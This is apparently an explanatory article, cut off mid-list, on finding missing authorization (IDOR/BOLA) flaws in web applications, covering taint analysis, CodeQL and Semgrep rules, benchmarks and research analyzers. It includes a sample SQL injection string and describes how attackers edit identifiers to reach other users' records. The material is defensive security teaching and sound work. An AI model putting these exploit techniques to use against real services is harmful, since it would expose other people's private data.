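# Finding missing access control with static analysis and language model review

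## What is a missing authorization check?

Most web applications hold data for many users, and each user should be able to reach only some of it. Access control is the code that keeps users within those limits, and it has two parts. Authentication establishes who the user is, usually through a password and then a session that the browser presents with every request. Authorization determines whether that user may perform a particular operation on a particular object, such as reading an invoice or deleting an account. A missing authorization weakness is a place where the software performs an operation without adequately checking that the caller is allowed to perform it.

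The login can work perfectly in such an application. The typical attacker is an ordinary customer with a valid account, who changes a number in a web address and receives somebody else's record. Developers sometimes blur the two parts by writing "auth" for both, an abbreviation that MITRE's *CWE-862* discourages for this reason. (MITRE is a US non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, a numbered catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software insecure.)

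Security engineers have long looked for missing authorization checks by reading source code, or by sending requests from different accounts and comparing the responses. Two automated methods also work from source code: static analysis, which examines code by fixed rules without running it, and review by a language model. Both are difficult because each application has its own policy on who may do what to which object, and often nobody has written it down. As Duarte, Oke and colleagues point out in *ABSENTIA* (2026), a function that returns any invoice to any logged-in user is a flaw if invoices are private but correct if they are shared documents.

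### An invoice endpoint in four versions

Suppose that a billing service has organizations as its customers, and that each organization has several members. The policy is that members of an organization may read that organization's invoices and nobody else may. One endpoint returns a single invoice. (An endpoint is a function in a web application that serves one kind of outside request; some authors say route or handler.) Here are four ways to write it:

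```python
# GET /orgs/<org_id>/invoices/<invoice_id>

def login_only(request, org_id, invoice_id):
    caller = require_login(request)      # error if nobody is logged in
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)   # error if no such invoice
    return invoice.as_json()

def link_only(request, org_id, invoice_id):
    caller = require_login(request)
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice.org_id != org_id:
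        raise NotFound()
    return invoice.as_json()

def member_only(request, org_id, invoice_id):
    caller = require_login(request)
    if not caller.belongs_to(org_id):
        raise Forbidden()
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
    return invoice.as_json()

def both_checks(request, org_id, invoice_id):
    caller = require_login(request)
    if not caller.belongs_to(org_id):
        raise Forbidden()
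    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice.org_id != org_id:
        raise NotFound()
    return invoice.as_json()
```

The client supplies both identifiers in the address and can set them to any value. For example, suppose invoice 7301 belongs to organization 12, and Ben is a member of organization 40 only. Ben can try two addresses.

| Version | Ben requests /orgs/12/invoices/7301 | Ben requests /orgs/40/invoices/7301 | Who can read invoice 7301 |
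|---|---|---|---|
| `login_only` | Gets the invoice | Gets the invoice | Anyone with an account |
| `link_only` | Gets the invoice | Gets an error | Anyone with an account who names organization 12 in the address |
| `member_only` | Gets an error | Gets the invoice | Any member of any organization |
| `both_checks` | Gets an error | Gets an error | Members of organization 12 |

`link_only` compares the invoice with the organization in the address, but Ben wrote the address, and the comparison doesn't involve the caller. `member_only` does test the caller, but Ben is a member of organization 40, so he passes. The next line then fetches the invoice by its number without checking who owns it. If the service lets anyone sign up and open an organization, `member_only` protects the invoices little better than `login_only`.

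The policy requires the caller to belong to the invoice's organization. `both_checks` ensures this by checking that the caller belongs to `org_id` and that the invoice's organization equals `org_id`. With only one of these checks, the client could pass it by choosing a suitable `org_id`. A developer could get the same protection from one test, `caller.belongs_to(invoice.org_id)`, which ignores the organization in the address.

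Mistakes similar to `member_only` occur in published software. GCVE's *CWE-639 Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key*, a public listing of vulnerabilities, includes a June 2026 advisory for praisonai-platform. The product's project endpoints are under a workspace's address, but they accepted any project number without checking that the workspace owned the project, so callers could read, change and delete projects in other workspaces.

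### Three weakness classes and two nicknames

In MITRE's CWE catalogue, CWE-862 (missing authorization) covers software that performs no authorization check when someone tries to access a resource or perform an action. CWE-863 (incorrect authorization) covers software that performs a check but does it incorrectly. CWE-639 (authorization bypass through a user-controlled key), which MITRE classifies as a special case of CWE-863, covers software that lets one user access another user's record by changing the value that identifies it.

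By these definitions, `login_only` is a case of CWE-862. `link_only` and `member_only` are cases of CWE-863, and also of CWE-639 because Ben gets in by editing a key. These categories overlap. MITRE illustrates CWE-639 with a database query that returns any invoice by its number, with no permission check. It illustrates CWE-862 with a bulletin board that logs a user in and then displays any private message the user names. Both examples have the same flaw, so a count of published vulnerabilities under any one of these CWE numbers will miss part of the class.

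Practitioners more often use the names IDOR (insecure direct object reference) and BOLA (broken object level authorization). Both describe a flaw in which a caller reaches another user's object by supplying its identifier. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (Kaur, 2026) uses IDOR for the technique of naming the object directly and BOLA for the underlying failure to verify that the user may access it. MITRE suspects that IDOR is a part of BOLA but notes that the relationship still needs investigation. Much of the research on detection treats the two as synonyms, and the difference matters little when the task is to find the missing check. "Broken access control" is a broader term that also covers, for example, an administrator's page open to every user.

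### What an adequate guard has to do

A guard is code that restricts which callers may reach an operation or an object. `link_only` and `member_only` both contain code that resembles a guard, so the presence of a check does little to show that access is properly restricted. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) gives four conditions that a check must meet to count as a guard, and a check can fail any one of them while meeting the others.

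1. It acts for the authenticated caller. `link_only` fails here, because the only party in its comparison is an organization that the client picked. MITRE's example for CWE-863 fails in the same way: a medical records program reads the user's role from a cookie, and an attacker can set that cookie to "Reader".
2. It concerns the object that the request accesses. `member_only` fails here, since it tests membership of organization 40 and then returns an invoice of organization 12.
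3. It ends the request when it fails. A membership test that writes a warning to a log and lets the function carry on protects nothing.
4. It is strong enough for the operation. Suppose that every member may read invoices but only accountants may cancel them. An endpoint that cancels invoices and copies its guard from `both_checks` lets every member cancel.

For the last condition, Yang and colleagues rank authority in four levels: none, read, write and full. Reading an object requires at least read authority, and creating, changing or deleting one requires at least write authority.

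The conditions must hold on every path through the endpoint before the access takes effect. A change takes effect when the statement that makes it runs, and a read takes effect when the data leaves the endpoint. This is why `both_checks` may load the invoice first and compare its organization afterwards. If a developer later adds a branch that returns the invoice as a PDF before the comparison runs, that branch has the same flaw as `member_only`, although the rest of the function is still sound.

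A check can appear to meet all four conditions and still let every user through. Yang and colleagues found such a check in a popular open-source business-intelligence platform, in the endpoint that deletes a personal access token (a credential that a user's scripts log in with). Before deleting the token, the code calls a standard permission library to test whether the caller may delete it, and stops the request if not. But the library tests only a description of the token, which the code builds from the caller's own user number, the caller's own organization and the token number in the request, using nothing from the stored token. The description therefore always presents the token as the caller's, so the check always passes, and any logged-in user who learns another user's token number can delete that token, even in another organization. The check fails the second condition, but a reader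 can see this only by tracing where each value came from.

### Where guards sit in real code

Yang and colleagues group the ways applications establish authority over an object into five kinds. The examples below apply these kinds to the invoice service.

| Kind of guard | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner comparison | `if invoice.owner_id != caller.id: raise Forbidden()` | The caller owns this invoice |
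| Query limited to the caller's rows | `invoices.find(id=invoice_id, org_id=caller.org_id)` | The database returns the invoice only if it belongs to the caller's organization |
| Permission call | `require(caller.can("read", invoice))` | A rule stored elsewhere allows this caller this operation |
| Link to a parent object | `if invoice.org_id != org_id: raise NotFound()` | The invoice belongs to the named organization; some other check must tie the caller to that organization |
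| Role gate | `protect("/billing", role="accountant")` | The caller holds a role; which invoices the role covers is left open |

A role gate often sits in middleware, code that the web framework runs before the endpoint, and may be several files away from the function it protects. Permission calls tend to sit deep in a service that the endpoint calls, though some frameworks attach them as a one-line annotation above the function. The syntax for the same kind of guard also varies by language and library.

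A role gate may not protect individual objects. MITRE warns that dividing users by role may not stop a user from reaching the data of others with the same role. For example, the gate in the table lets in an accountant at organization 40 as well as one at organization 12.

Because the check can be in any of these places, a reviewer can't always tell from a single function whether it is missing. `login_only` looks wrong on its own, but it would be safe if some middleware had already matched the caller to the invoice. Duarte and colleagues say that the line that loads the invoice is a defect only if nothing else in the application has restricted the caller. Finding that line is easy, and taint analysis, which tracks untrusted input to a dangerous operation, can do it. The harder part is establishing that no guard exists elsewhere and knowing what the guard should have enforced.

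### How common and how costly the class is

Broken access control ranked first in both the 2021 and 2025 editions of the Top 10 list of web application risks from OWASP, an open community for software security. According to OWASP figures reported by CPO Magazine, 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one of the 40 weaknesses in this category. The true share may well be higher, because testing counts only the weaknesses that the testers' methods can find.

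MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), the latest edition of that ranking, lists four entries from this family:

| Weakness | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2024 | Flaws that attackers are known to have exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-862, missing authorization | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| CWE-863, incorrect authorization | 17 | 18 | 4 |
| CWE-284, improper access control (a broad parent class) | 19 | Unranked | 1 |
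| CWE-639, user-controlled key | 24 | 30 | 0 |

Some of the rise from ninth to fourth place may come from a change in how weaknesses were classified. The ranking draws on 39,080 public vulnerability records. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), earlier editions mapped specific weaknesses to a simplified set of 130, whereas the 2025 edition used the labels that the reporting organizations gave.

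The last column is a more serious qualification. Missing authorization ranks fourth overall, yet MITRE (2025) leaves it out of the ten leading weaknesses among vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Operating system command injection, ninth overall, has 20 such cases. The ranking cannot distinguish between two possible explanations: attackers may gain less from missing authorization, or they may leave fewer traces because the malicious request is well formed and comes from a valid user.

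Bug bounty reports show in more detail what attackers could do. On HackerOne, a platform where organizations invite outside researchers to report flaws, Kaur took the 200 most upvoted public reports from January 2021 to January 2026 tagged "IDOR" or "Improper Access Control". Filtering left 107 for full classification, and 84 of those were real cases of BOLA. In 41.7% of the 84, the attacker could change something that belonged to another user, such as by deleting or approving it. A tester who only tries to read other users' data would miss these cases. In one report, a Mozilla endpoint deleted an account when it received the owner's email address, without checking that the address belonged to the person logged in.

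Kaur's taxonomy has six families. Two are direct reading and unauthorized changes. A third is crossing the boundary between organizations, as Ben does. HackerOne itself had this flaw in an endpoint that accepted any organization's identifier and returned that organization's private bug reports. A fourth covers attacks that first collect an identifier from another endpoint that leaks it. Because of these attacks, long random identifiers are a weak substitute for a check. The fifth covers objects in an unusual state, such as a customer record that a staff member should no longer be able to access, and the sixth covers requests in which the client supplies the ownership field.

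These shares describe popular reports from companies that choose to publish. They would probably differ in banking or health care, where fewer companies do. A language model did most of the classifying, under human review. Kaur independently coded 20 reports and agreed with the model on 17. They disagreed mainly about whether to classify a report as direct reading or unauthorized changes, so the 41.7% is approximate.

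Many machine-learning conferences run peer review on a platform called OpenReview. In November 2025, according to Duarte and colleagues, a single broken access control flaw in its programming interface exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs (who oversee a paper's reviews) for more than 10,000 submissions to the ICLR 2026 conference. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organizers could no longer tell which reviews the breach had influenced. They restored all scores to their pre-breach values and gave every submission a new area chair, but they could not make the reviewers anonymous again.

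### How to measure a tool that looks for these flaws

Suppose an application has 200 endpoints, and 10 of them lack an adequate guard. A tool reports 16 endpoints and is right about 8. Its recall, the share of real flaws that it reports, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are real flaws, is 8 out of 16, or 50%. The 8 false reports are only about 4% of the 190 sound endpoints, but they make up half of what somebody has to read. Because real flaws are rare among endpoints, even a low rate of false alarms greatly reduces precision.

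Recall is easy to inflate. A tool that reports all 200 endpoints has a recall of 100% but a precision of 5%, and its report doesn't help developers find the flaws. Researchers therefore also run tools on the repaired code and count separated pairs, which are flaws that a tool reports in the vulnerable version but not in the repaired one. A tool that reports every endpoint separates no pairs. If a tool finds 8 of the 10 flaws, and still reports 3 of those 8 after the developers fix all 10 endpoints, it has separated 5 pairs out of 10. Something other than the missing guard probably triggered the 3 remaining reports, perhaps just the presence of an invoice number in a query.

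Duarte and colleagues built 30 such pairs from published advisories and their fixes, and Yang and colleagues used 69. The measure has a weakness, since a fix can be incomplete, and a report on the repaired version may then be correct. Recall and precision also have weaknesses. Nobody knows every flaw in a real application, so recall covers only the flaws that somebody has already found and published. Precision requires judging every report, which Duarte and colleagues left to a language model.

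## Why do taint analysis and standard rules miss it?

Taint analysis is the usual automated method for finding injection flaws, in which part of an attacker's input becomes part of a command that the program runs. The billing service can have such a flaw too. Suppose that members can search their organization's invoices by the text of the memo line:

```python
# GET /orgs/<org_id>/invoices/search?memo=<text>

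def search_invoices(request, org_id):
    caller = require_login(request)
    if not caller.belongs_to(org_id):
        raise Forbidden()
    org = int(org_id)
    pattern = "%" + request.args["memo"] + "%"
    sql = f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE org_id = {org} AND memo LIKE '{pattern}'"
    return db.execute(sql)
```

The membership test here is correct, but Ben, who belongs to organization 40, can search for `x' OR org_id = 12 --`. The quotation mark ends the search text, the database treats the rest as part of the command, and the two hyphens make the leftover characters a comment. Ben then receives all of organization 12's invoices.

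### How taint analysis finds the injection

1. **Source.** The analyzer marks every value that comes from the request as tainted. Here these are `org_id` and the memo text.
2. **Propagation.** A value computed from a tainted value becomes tainted too. The mark passes from the memo text to `pattern`, and from `pattern` to `sql`.
3. **Sanitizer.** Some operations make input harmless, and their results lose the mark. `int(org_id)` returns a whole number or fails, and a whole number can't carry a database command, so `org` is clean.
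4. **Sink.** The rule lists operations that must not receive tainted values. One of them is the first argument of `db.execute`, which the database runs as a command.
5. **Alert.** The tainted `sql` reaches the sink, so the analyzer reports the path from the memo text to `db.execute`.

The standard repair keeps the command fixed and passes the input separately:

```python
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE org_id = ? AND memo LIKE ?", [org, pattern])
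```

The memo text still reaches the database, but only as a value for comparison. The first argument is now a constant, so the alert disappears and the tool has distinguished the two versions.

As Duarte and colleagues explain, an injection rule names the functions that read input and the operations that must not receive it unchecked. Those functions belong to the language and its libraries, so one rule works for every application that uses them. The rule doesn't need to define concepts specific to an application, such as an invoice.

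### The same steps on a missing guard

`login_only` returns any invoice to anyone with an account, and `both_checks` is safe. A rule might treat `load_invoice` as a sink.

| Step | `login_only` (flawed) | `both_checks` (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | `invoice_id` | `invoice_id` |
| Propagation | Straight into the lookup | Straight into the lookup |
| Sanitizer | None | None |
| Sink | `load_invoice` | `load_invoice` |
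| Alert | Yes | Yes |

Without `load_invoice` on the list of sinks, the rule reports neither version. No sanitizer could distinguish the two versions, because the identifier 7301 is valid and an honest member of organization 12 sends it too.

The same thing happens when the guard is part of the query. In an example from Duarte and colleagues, the repair adds one condition to a database lookup, requiring the invoice's account to be that of the logged-in user. The identifier enters the same lookup before and after the repair.

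Some commercial rules do report database lookups that use a key the user controls. On the support forum of Veracode, which sells code scanning, a customer asked how to resolve one of these alerts. A Veracode employee recommended an authorization check, but added that the tool would probably still flag the code afterwards and that the customer would have to document the mitigation. Such an alert can remind a developer to check who may use the key, but it can't confirm that the developer has done so.

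Counting any comparison on the invoice as a sanitizer would not fix the rule, because `link_only` would then pass even though it compares the invoice only with an organization that the client picked. A rule that accepted only comparisons with untainted values would reject the comparison in `both_checks`, where `org_id` also comes from the client. That comparison is useful only because an earlier line established that the caller belongs to `org_id`. A taint mark records whether a value came from outside. As Yang and colleagues point out, an authorization analysis must also determine whose value it is, for example the caller's, the client's or the stored object's.

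Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) compares two endpoints that fetch a user by ID with the same line of code. One returns the whole record, including a passport number, and the other returns only a username and an email address that the application means to be public. Semgrep, which makes one of the best-known analyzers, says static tools can often detect input flowing into a data lookup, but concedes that deciding whether the lookup is a vulnerability requires knowing what the application is for.

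Data flow does help in a related case, where a permission check exists but depends on data the user controls. CodeQL's *User-controlled bypass of security check* documents a JavaScript query that looks for such checks. MITRE's medical records program has this flaw because it takes the user's role from a cookie, so data flows from the cookie (the source) to the permission check (the sink). `login_only` has no permission check for the data to flow into.

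### One bad path, or a guard on every path

The two kinds of flaw call for different evidence:

- An injection exists if **some path** leads from a source to a sink without passing a sanitizer.
- An endpoint is properly authorized if, on **every path** to an object, a guard has established that the policy permits this caller to perform this operation on this object.

Logically, one path is enough to prove either flaw, since an endpoint has an authorization flaw if even one path lacks an adequate guard. But an analyzer reports an injection when it finds a source, a sink and a connection between them, whereas it reports an authorization flaw when it finds no adequate guard. It therefore has to recognize every guard, and it raises a false alarm when it misses one.

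It must also judge whether a guard it has found is adequate. Duarte and colleagues write the policy as a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), which is true when user *u* may act on resource *r*. The code of `login_only` doesn't contain this relation. Injection rules have a similar weakness because they can miss a sanitizer that a team wrote itself, but adding that function to a list solves the problem. Adding a function to a list of guards identifies it as a guard but doesn't specify which callers, objects and operations it covers.

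The position of a check matters. When Yang and colleagues had their tool accept a genuine check anywhere in the code, it flagged 49 of the vulnerable versions in their 69 pairs instead of 61. The 12 it no longer flagged had a genuine check, but it came after the access, sat on another branch, or could be avoided by a choice the client made. A search for any check would therefore pass all 12.

### What CodeQL and Semgrep ship

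GitHub's CodeQL turns a program into a database and runs queries over it. Semgrep matches patterns against the structure of the code. Both support taint analysis and come with large collections of ready-made rules. In November 2025, CodeQL's default suite ran 483 security queries, and its extended suite added 135 more (CodeQL, 2025).

One of these queries is for IDOR, but it works only on C#. Yang and colleagues reviewed the queries that CodeQL labels with access-control weaknesses for JavaScript, TypeScript, Python, Java and Go, and found none about authorization for individual objects. The C# query belongs to the extended suite and has medium precision, according to CodeQL's *Insecure Direct Object Reference* page. The example on that page is a method that lets any user edit any comment by number. One repaired version checks that the current user is the comment's author, and another admits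 only administrators.

CodeQL's *Predicate hasInsecureDirectObjectReference* matches a method that modifies a resource chosen by a user-supplied identifier and "does not check anything based on the current user". It doesn't cover endpoints that only read, so the query would miss `login_only` even if somebody rewrote the service in C#. This gap is large, because attackers could change another user's data in fewer than half of the cases that Kaur classified. The query would also miss an endpoint that deletes an invoice after the membership test from `member_only`, because that test involves the current user, even though it concerns the wrong organization.

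A companion query covers sensitive actions, such as editing, deleting or opening an administrator's page, that have no authorization check at all. CodeQL's *Module MissingFunctionLevelAccessControlQuery* lists three places where the query looks for a check: an attribute on the method, the method's code, and an XML configuration file. CodeQL's *Missing function level access control* gives as a correct example a delete method with a bare `[Authorize]` attribute, which in Microsoft's web framework admits any logged-in user. Its XML example turns away only anonymous visitors. Both checks would be right for a page that every user may open, but for an invoice they amount to `login_only`.

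These queries can also raise false alarms when a team writes its own access check. *False positive* (alensiljak, 2024) describes a C# project that uses a custom attribute to check whether the user may perform a given system function. The two queries raised dozens of suspected false alarms there. The reply on GitHub was that general rules could hardly recognize such an attribute, and that the team would have to dismiss the alerts unless it could suggest a heuristic. But some of the IDOR alerts may have been correct. The attribute is enough if permission to edit events covers every event in the system, but not if users may edit only their own.

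Semgrep's ready-made authorization rules are similar. According to Duarte and colleagues, the rules in both tools check for a particular framework's conventional guard. Route-detect, a 2023 open-source project that works with Semgrep, looks for authentication and authorization mistakes in web routes, and Yang and colleagues describe its target as route guards. Checking for guards is useful for finding an administrator's page that somebody forgot to protect, but much less useful for the invoice service, where all four versions of the endpoint call `require_login`. A rule that counts this call as a guard accepts all four, and a rule that doesn't recognize it flags all four.

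### What a team can catch with its own rule

A team that knows its policy is in a much better position. It can put the policy into one function and then forbid every other way of loading an invoice:

```python
# billing/invoice_access.py

def load_invoice_for(caller, invoice_id):
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
    if not caller.belongs_to(invoice.org_id):
        raise NotFound()
    return invoice
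```

```yaml
rules:
  - id: invoice-loaded-without-caller
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Use load_invoice_for(caller, invoice_id), which checks membership.
    pattern: load_invoice(...)
    paths:
      exclude:
        - billing/invoice_access.py
```

This Semgrep rule reports every call to `load_invoice` outside the one file that may use it. At first it flags all four versions of the endpoint, including the safe one. Once the team has moved them to the new function, the rule reports nothing until somebody writes another direct call. It doesn't need to analyze paths or policy across the application, because it only searches for a name. Semgrep's documentation makes a related recommendation to build access checks into helper functions or decorators that developers can apply consistently across routes.

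The rule misses an endpoint that queries the invoice table directly or reaches invoices through a customer record. It also misses an endpoint that passes the wrong person as `caller`, or that cancels an invoice after checking only for permission to read it. Each further route to the data needs another rule, and somebody has to know that the route exists.

A custom rule can also stop a known mistake from coming back. Indico, an open-source application for managing conferences, had an endpoint that returned a user's account information. Its code first stored the caller in the variable `user`, then replaced it with the requested user's record and called `user.can_be_modified(user)`. That call checks whether the requested user may modify their own account, so it always passes. Semgrep says static tools typically won't catch such a mistake in custom code unless a team writes a special rule for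 it. In Semgrep's syntax, the pattern `$X.can_be_modified($X)` would match this mistake, because `$X` must stand for the same expression in both places. The pattern is precise because somebody has already found and understood the flaw. It would find nothing in an application that names its permission function differently.

### How the ready-made rules performed

Two groups ran both tools on published access-control flaws in 2026.

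| Test | Rules that ran | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duarte and colleagues: 30 flaws | CodeQL's extended suite; Semgrep's security, OWASP and language packs | Found 0 | Found 0 |
| Yang and colleagues: 69 pairs of vulnerable and fixed endpoints | CodeQL's queries for five access-control weaknesses; Semgrep's OWASP rules for broken access control, and route-detect | Flagged 0% of vulnerable and 0% of fixed versions | Flagged 17.1% of vulnerable and 16.2% of fixed versions; separated 1.0% of pairs |

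The percentages are averages over 35 code repositories, because a single repository supplied 15 of the 69 pairs. CodeQL did not run on the 26 pairs written in Go.

In the first test, Semgrep found none of the 30 flaws it was supposed to find, although it made 6,398 reports on the vulnerable versions, or about 213 per flaw. Only 66 of the reports concerned a file or route involved in the flaw, and none of those described the flaw itself. The other reports may be correct, since they concern different problems.

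In the second test, Semgrep's rules did fire on some of the endpoints. But they fired almost as often after the developers had repaired the code, so the missing guard can't have triggered most of the alerts. Yang and colleagues also ran the tools on 41 endpoints with flaws they had discovered themselves. CodeQL flagged none of them, and Semgrep flagged three, but none of Semgrep's alerts was within five lines of the access that an attacker would abuse.

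CodeQL did much better on injection. Duarte and colleagues ran it on the injection cases of the OWASP Benchmark, a set of small artificial programs with known answers. In Java it caught practically all the vulnerable cases but also flagged 51% of the safe ones, a gap of 49 percentage points. In Python the gap was only about 18 points. Even for injection, the results depend heavily on how well the rules fit the language.

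### Are ready-made rules a fair test?

CodeQL was almost certain to score zero, because its only IDOR query is for C# and neither benchmark contains any C#. Duarte and colleagues say they expected no detections and ran the two analyzers because it cost nothing. They left out two research tools that combine taint analysis with a language model, arguing that zeros would reflect only what those tools can express. The same objection applies to the zeros they published.

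They interpret the result as consistent with a limit on what such rules can express, but it is equally consistent with nobody having written the rules. The argument for a real limit is that whether an access check is missing depends on the policy, and the results don't strengthen that argument. The benchmarks also don't cover research analyzers that try to infer the policy from the code.

Semgrep suggests that teams catch these flaws by writing rules for each application, but neither group did this. A fair test would be hard to run, because a researcher who has read the advisory can write a pattern that matches the flaw exactly, and a perfect score wouldn't show that such rules can find unknown flaws. A better experiment would have each project's maintainers write rules from their own policy, without knowing the flaw, and would report the hours they spent.

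The test is quite fair, though, for a team that turns on a scanner and leaves its rules unchanged. It was somewhat generous to CodeQL, because it used the extended suite, which doesn't run by default. Such a team should treat a clean report from either tool as almost no evidence that its endpoints stop one user from accessing another's objects.

### Taint analysis with the policy supplied

*Taint Analysis for Graph APIs Focusing on Broken Access Control* (Lambers, Sakizloglou and colleagues, 2026) applies taint analysis to GitHub's GraphQL interface and relies on a person to define the access control policy. GraphQL is a language for requesting data from a web service. Its schema lists the types of object the service holds and the calls that read or change them.

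The method marks types of object as tainted, whereas ordinary taint analysis marks input. An analyst picks the types that need protection, in this case repositories, projects and issues. A source is a call that creates such an object, and a sink is a call that later reads, changes or deletes it. The researchers described each call as a rule with two diagrams, showing the data that must exist before the call and the data that exists after it. A program then compared the rules and listed every pair in which the first call creates something that the second can use.

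It found six pairs, such as creating an issue and then updating it. The analyst then looked up each pair in GitHub's documentation, which served as the policy. The documentation covered five, but the researchers found no explicit rule for the sixth, creating a project and then deleting it.

The researchers then tested the live service with accounts for the repository's owner, a collaborator, and a collaborator whose access token had no permissions. Each pair of tests had one that should succeed and one that GitHub should refuse. For example, in one test the owner creates an issue and the collaborator updates it, which the policy allows. In the matching test, the collaborator whose token has no permissions tries the same update. Six more tests made sure the set covered every role. All 18 tests gave the expected result, so GitHub does restrict who can delete projects, even though the researchers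 found no documentation of it.

Lambers and colleagues define broken access control as a mismatch between the policy and the running service. For a call *c* that a user makes in a certain role, let *P*(*c*) be true if the policy allows it, and let *I*(*c*) be true if the service allows it. Access control is broken wherever *P*(*c*) ≠ *I*(*c*), whether the service wrongly permits the call or wrongly refuses it. Testers can determine *I* by sending requests to the service, but they need another source for *P*, which in this study was an analyst with the documentation.

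A second application concerned a problem a user had already reported on GitHub's forum. Comparing two branches of a repository required a certain permission when the client logged in by one method but not when it used a newer type of token. The analysis pointed to the relevant pair of calls and tests reproduced the difference, so the study confirmed one known problem but found no new flaw.

Taint analysis listed the combinations for the analyst to examine here. It did not determine whether any of them was safe, and it did not analyze GitHub's own code. Lambers and colleagues prove that the list includes every case in which the use directly follows the creation, but it can miss longer chains. For example, nobody can create a repository and immediately delete an issue in it, because another call has to create the issue first. The method also assumes that users can't change their own roles through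 the interface.

The researchers did most of the work manually. They translated the schema, wrote the rule for each call, compared the pairs with the documentation and wrote the tests. In the main example, this work covered three types of object in repositories owned by personal accounts.

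## Can a static analyzer infer the rule the application meant to enforce?

Lambers and colleagues relied on an analyst to specify GitHub's policy. Since 2011, several research groups have tried to infer an application's policy from the application itself, without a language model. Their tools look for evidence of the policy, such as a check that most endpoints perform, a link that only administrators see, or a database column that records who owns each row.

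This evidence is often enough to establish who owns an object, but it is much weaker for identifying exceptions to ownership, such as data that everyone may read or objects that several people share.

### Comparing code with similar code

Two of the earliest tools appeared in 2011. One, described by Sun, Xu and Su in *Static Detection of Access Control Vulnerabilities in Web Applications*, is based on the idea that developers show a link only to the users who are supposed to follow it. A developer specifies where each role enters the application and which session values identify the role, in a file of at most ten lines. The tool then maps the pages each role can reach by following links. It treats a page as privileged if the administrator can reach it this way but an ordinary user can't, and works out what an ordinary user would get by typing its address. If both roles would get the same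 output, the tool reports the page. In SCARF, a program for running conferences, it found a settings page that ordinary users had no link to but could open and edit.

These site maps compare roles, so they don't distinguish one customer from another. Every member of every organization sees links to the invoice endpoint, so all four versions of it would pass. The tool also misses an administrator's page mistakenly linked from an ordinary user's page, unless a developer lists the administrator's page as privileged.

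Son, McKinley and Shmatikov (2011), in *RoleCast*, compared checks instead of links. Their tool works in four steps:

1. It finds every statement that adds, changes or deletes database rows, and the conditions that determine whether the program reaches it.
2. It keeps the conditions whose failure ends the request, since that is how a security check normally behaves.
3. It groups the code by user role. Applications of that period usually kept administrators' pages and customers' pages in separate files, so the tool chooses groups that share as few files as possible.
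4. Within each group, it finds the variables that most of the code tests before a write, and reports the writes that skip the test.

Suppose five endpoints change invoices, and all five require a login. If four also test membership, RoleCast reports the fifth. If only two do, RoleCast doesn't count the test as part of the role's security logic, so it doesn't report the other three. It would report a write with no check before it, but these three still check for a login.

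In 2014, Monshizadeh, Naldurg and Venkatakrishnan added ownership to this approach with a tool called MACE. A person first marks the variables that hold the current user's identity. If the program stores one of these variables in a new row, MACE infers that users own the rows of that table. It then looks for code that reaches the same data with weaker protection. *MOCGuard* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that marking the variables took about 50 minutes for two applications.

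### When nobody wrote the check

Comparison works only if most of the code is right. If every invoice endpoint is a copy of `login_only`, the endpoints are consistent and the tool reports nothing.

MACE's source code isn't public, so Liu and colleagues rebuilt it for Java and ran it on 37 applications. It found 47 of 161 confirmed flaws and raised 22 false alarms. They attribute the 114 misses to applications whose developers never wrote the check correctly anywhere. They also cite MPChecker, a 2022 tool for distributed cloud systems, for the finding that more than 60% of such flaws involve operations that no part of the program guards. If web applications are similar, a tool that only compares parts of a program with each other would miss more than half of their flaws.

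The 114 misses are weaker evidence than they seem. Elsewhere in the same paper, Liu and colleagues attribute them to MACE's failure to recognize which data users own, and they don't separate the two causes. *Detecting Broken Object-Level Authorization Vulnerabilities in Database-Backed Applications* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) supports this other explanation. Its rebuild of MACE for PHP failed to find 79 of the 104 missing ownership checks that the team's own tool found, which they explain by saying that MACE infers ownership only from statements that add rows. Both teams also compared MACE with their own tools.

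In *Finding Security Bugs in Web Applications*, Near and Jackson report two flaws in MediumClone, a small open-source blogging platform. In the first, the page for editing a profile checked that the profile belonged to the user, but the action that saved the changes did not. Comparing the two would reveal the omission. The second flaw let anyone update any blog post, even without logging in. The developers evidently meant users to edit only their own posts, but no code enforced this. Near and Jackson say that their earlier tool, which looked for inconsistent checks, would have had difficulty finding this flaw.

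### A catalogue of common rules

Near and Jackson's 2016 tool, SPACE, compares the code with a fixed catalogue of access patterns, so it doesn't matter what the rest of the application does. The catalogue has seven patterns:

- Owners may read and change what they own.
- Anyone may read public objects.
- Everything else requires a login.
- A stored permission record can grant a user access to an object.
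- Users may update only their own profiles.
- Administrators may do everything.
- An application can store its own roles, each with its own permissions.

A person has to map the application's object types to the catalogue. For MediumClone this took two entries, one stating that `User` is a user and the other that `Post` is an object whose `user` field names its owner. SPACE then runs the code with symbols in place of real values to derive the condition under which each read or write happens. If it finds a case where the code allows an access that no pattern in the catalogue allows, it reports a flaw and shows the case to the developer. For the profile update, the code set no condition, whereas the catalogue required the profile to belong to the current user.

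SPACE found both flaws in MediumClone, including the one that a comparison would miss. Its weakness is that the catalogue may not include an application's policy. For example, the ownership pattern links an object directly to a user, but the billing service's invoices belong to organizations.

### Reading ownership from the database

The most recent tools get much of this correspondence from the database. MOCGuard, the tool that Liu and colleagues built, is the easiest to follow on the invoice example. Suppose for the moment that each invoice belongs to one account instead of an organization:

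```sql
CREATE TABLE accounts (
  id INT PRIMARY KEY, email TEXT, password TEXT);

CREATE TABLE invoices (
  id INT PRIMARY KEY, account_id INT, total INT,
  FOREIGN KEY (account_id) REFERENCES accounts (id));

CREATE TABLE invoice_lines (
  id INT PRIMARY KEY, invoice_id INT, description TEXT);
```

1. **Find the users.** MOCGuard looks for column names that contain "pass", "token" or "auth". The `password` column identifies `accounts` as the table of users.
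2. **Find what they own.** The foreign key in `invoices` refers to `accounts`, so each invoice has an owner, and `account_id` names that owner.
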